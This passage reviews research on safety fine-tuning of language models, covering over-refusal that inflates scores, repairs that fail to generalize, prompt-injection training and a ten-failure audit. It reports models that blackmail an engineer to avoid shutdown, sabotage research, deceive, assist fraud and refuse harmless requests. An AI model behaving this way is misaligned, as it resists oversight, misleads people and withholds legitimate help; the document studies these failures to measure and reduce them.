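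Progress is measured as how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training closed. Going from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. On the HarmBench test, the methods that failed the check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, and those that passed closed 28.6%. On another test, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model that failed the check helped with only 6% of harmless requests. A developer who looked only at the score for harmful requests would have preferred the models that refused too much.

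### Repairs that do not spread

Training can also reduce the target failure only in situations like those in the training data, without changing any other failure rate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

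They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. It worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons:

| Training data | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasons | about 3% |
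| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran broader automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not improve the audit results, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much safer in general. A failure profile based only on the tests would suggest that the problem had almost disappeared.

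Training on advice data generalized better than training on dilemmas similar to the tests. In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples were quite different from the tests because the AI faced no dilemma itself and used no tools. They still matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

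The quality of the advice about ethics mattered a great deal. Before the training, a model had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

Another approach was to train a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to resemble the blackmail test. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

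Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training and none of those dilemmas. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

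Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of another Anthropic team seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training can generalize well even if most do not.

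### How to tell poor spread from displacement

A repair that doesn't spread leaves an old failure in place, while displacement makes another failure more common. Suppose a model deceives people in 20% of test dilemmas and 10% of office tasks, and refuses 1% of harmless requests. Two repairs could do equally well on the test dilemmas and have quite different effects elsewhere:

| Failure | Before | Repair that does not spread | Repair with a side effect |
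|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in test dilemmas | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Deception in office tasks | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The first repair needs more varied training data, and the second needs a way to keep the honesty without the extra refusals. To know which repair to make, the developer needs the "before" column for every row. Without it, someone who saw that the first model still deceived people in 10% of office tasks might conclude that the training had shifted deception into those tasks.

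It is also hard to tell whether safety training caused failures that people discover later. A year after the original blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The original tests therefore didn't cover everything, but these other failures may have existed before any training against blackmail.

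In most of the single-test results from Chen and colleagues, gains on the targeted test seem to carry over poorly to other tests. When each group of agents targeted one test of harmful requests, its best model did much better on that test. On three other tests of the same failure, the average change was close to zero, with one score rising and two falling.

In another experiment, the agents trained a model against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is reading. They closed 70.9% of the gap on the test they targeted and 2.0% on a second test. On a third, the model did worse than before, by 11.9% of the gap. Training against a failure can therefore make the same failure more common in another setting. A developer who tracks prompt injection as a single category could see an improvement or a decline, depending on which tests the runs come from.

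One agent's proposal describes a plausible way for a side effect to arise. The agent was trying to stop a small model from repeating false statements under pressure. For example, the model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but would answer Sydney if the request included a document with that error. Training the model to ignore any text added to a question might fix this, but it might then also ignore an added instruction to answer in a certain format.

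The agent solved this by training the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statements and accept the true ones, so it could not succeed by ignoring all added text. The agent also included examples in which the model had to follow harmless formatting instructions.

### Training against ten failures at once

It is possible to reduce one safety failure without making the others worse. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues targeted one failure at a time. They acknowledge that they could have missed a new failure elsewhere, so they ran a second set of experiments on ten failures together.

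Twelve AI agents spent a week fine-tuning GLM-4-32B, an open model, and another twelve did the same with the larger Qwen2.5-72B. After each attempt, an automated auditing tool called Petri held 548 conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and a model scored each one for all ten failures. The overall score was

(n / 10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n)^(1/n)

where n is the number of failures that improved and each c is the percentage of the gap closed for one of them. A model that closed 20% of the gap on all ten failures would score 20. One that closed 50% on a single failure and nothing on the others would score only 5, so there was little to gain from a narrow repair.

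Chen and colleagues rejected even a high-scoring model if any of the ten failures became significantly worse or if the model refused more harmless requests. They also rejected models that wrote nonsense, noticed more often that they were being tested, or lost ability in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The best models that passed scored 21.6 for GLM and 38.7 for Qwen, and both improved on all ten failures. A GLM model that failed the over-refusal check scored much higher, at 48.0. These are the percentages of the gap that the two GLM models closed:

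| Failure | Best model that passed | Model rejected for over-refusal | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% | +55.8 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% | +47.8 |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% | +44.5 |
| Help with harmful activities | 9.4% | 43.2% | +33.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% | +31.2 |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% | +25.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% | +23.0 |
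| Emotional reliance | 14.2% | 30.2% | +16.0 |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% | +6.0 |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% | −6.9 |

The ten failures mostly improved together. Of the 340 GLM models that Chen and colleagues scored, 116 improved on all ten, as did 141 of the 227 Qwen models. Helping with harmful activities was the failure that most often got worse, in 135 of the GLM models and 51 of the Qwen models. Most of these declines were small enough to be due to chance, and only two models in the whole experiment failed the check for a significant decline. This is good evidence that training can reduce many failures without making others on the same list worse.

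The study by Chen and colleagues provides less evidence about training against one failure, because the agents knew they had to improve on all ten failures and received lower scores if they neglected any. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can worsen another. They cite work by Africa and Mani on consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant parts of a request change. If the model already tends to behave badly, this training can strengthen that tendency.

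The check for a significant decline could also miss a real one, since 548 conversations are few for detecting a change in a rare failure. Scoring severity and using the same conversations for both versions probably helped, but a rare failure could still become much more common without triggering the check.

The main side effect was over-refusal, which was the reason for rejecting 69 of the 73 rejected GLM models, including every one that scored higher than the winner. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing an entirely harmless request). The original GLM model averaged 1.011, the winner 1.047 and the rejected model in the table 1.871. If every over-refusal were rated 5 and every other conversation 1, the models would have over-refused in about 0.3%, 1.2% and 22% of conversations.

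The winner therefore probably refuses slightly more than the original, as does the winning Qwen model (1.015, up from 1.002). Both were just within the limit, which allowed for measurement error. The over-refusal ratings also came from the conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, so a developer whose customers mostly ask ordinary questions would need a separate test to find out how often the trained model refuses them.

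A similar method worked on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, under the same rule that none of the ten failures could get worse, the early version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

All these checks protect only what somebody thought to measure. The four Qwen models with the highest scores all refused too much and had also become worse at arithmetic, which Chen and colleagues caught because they tested it. They did not test whether the models had become worse at planning a refund or choosing the right tool, or whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who used one of these models in a shop's agent would have to measure its failure profile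 again.
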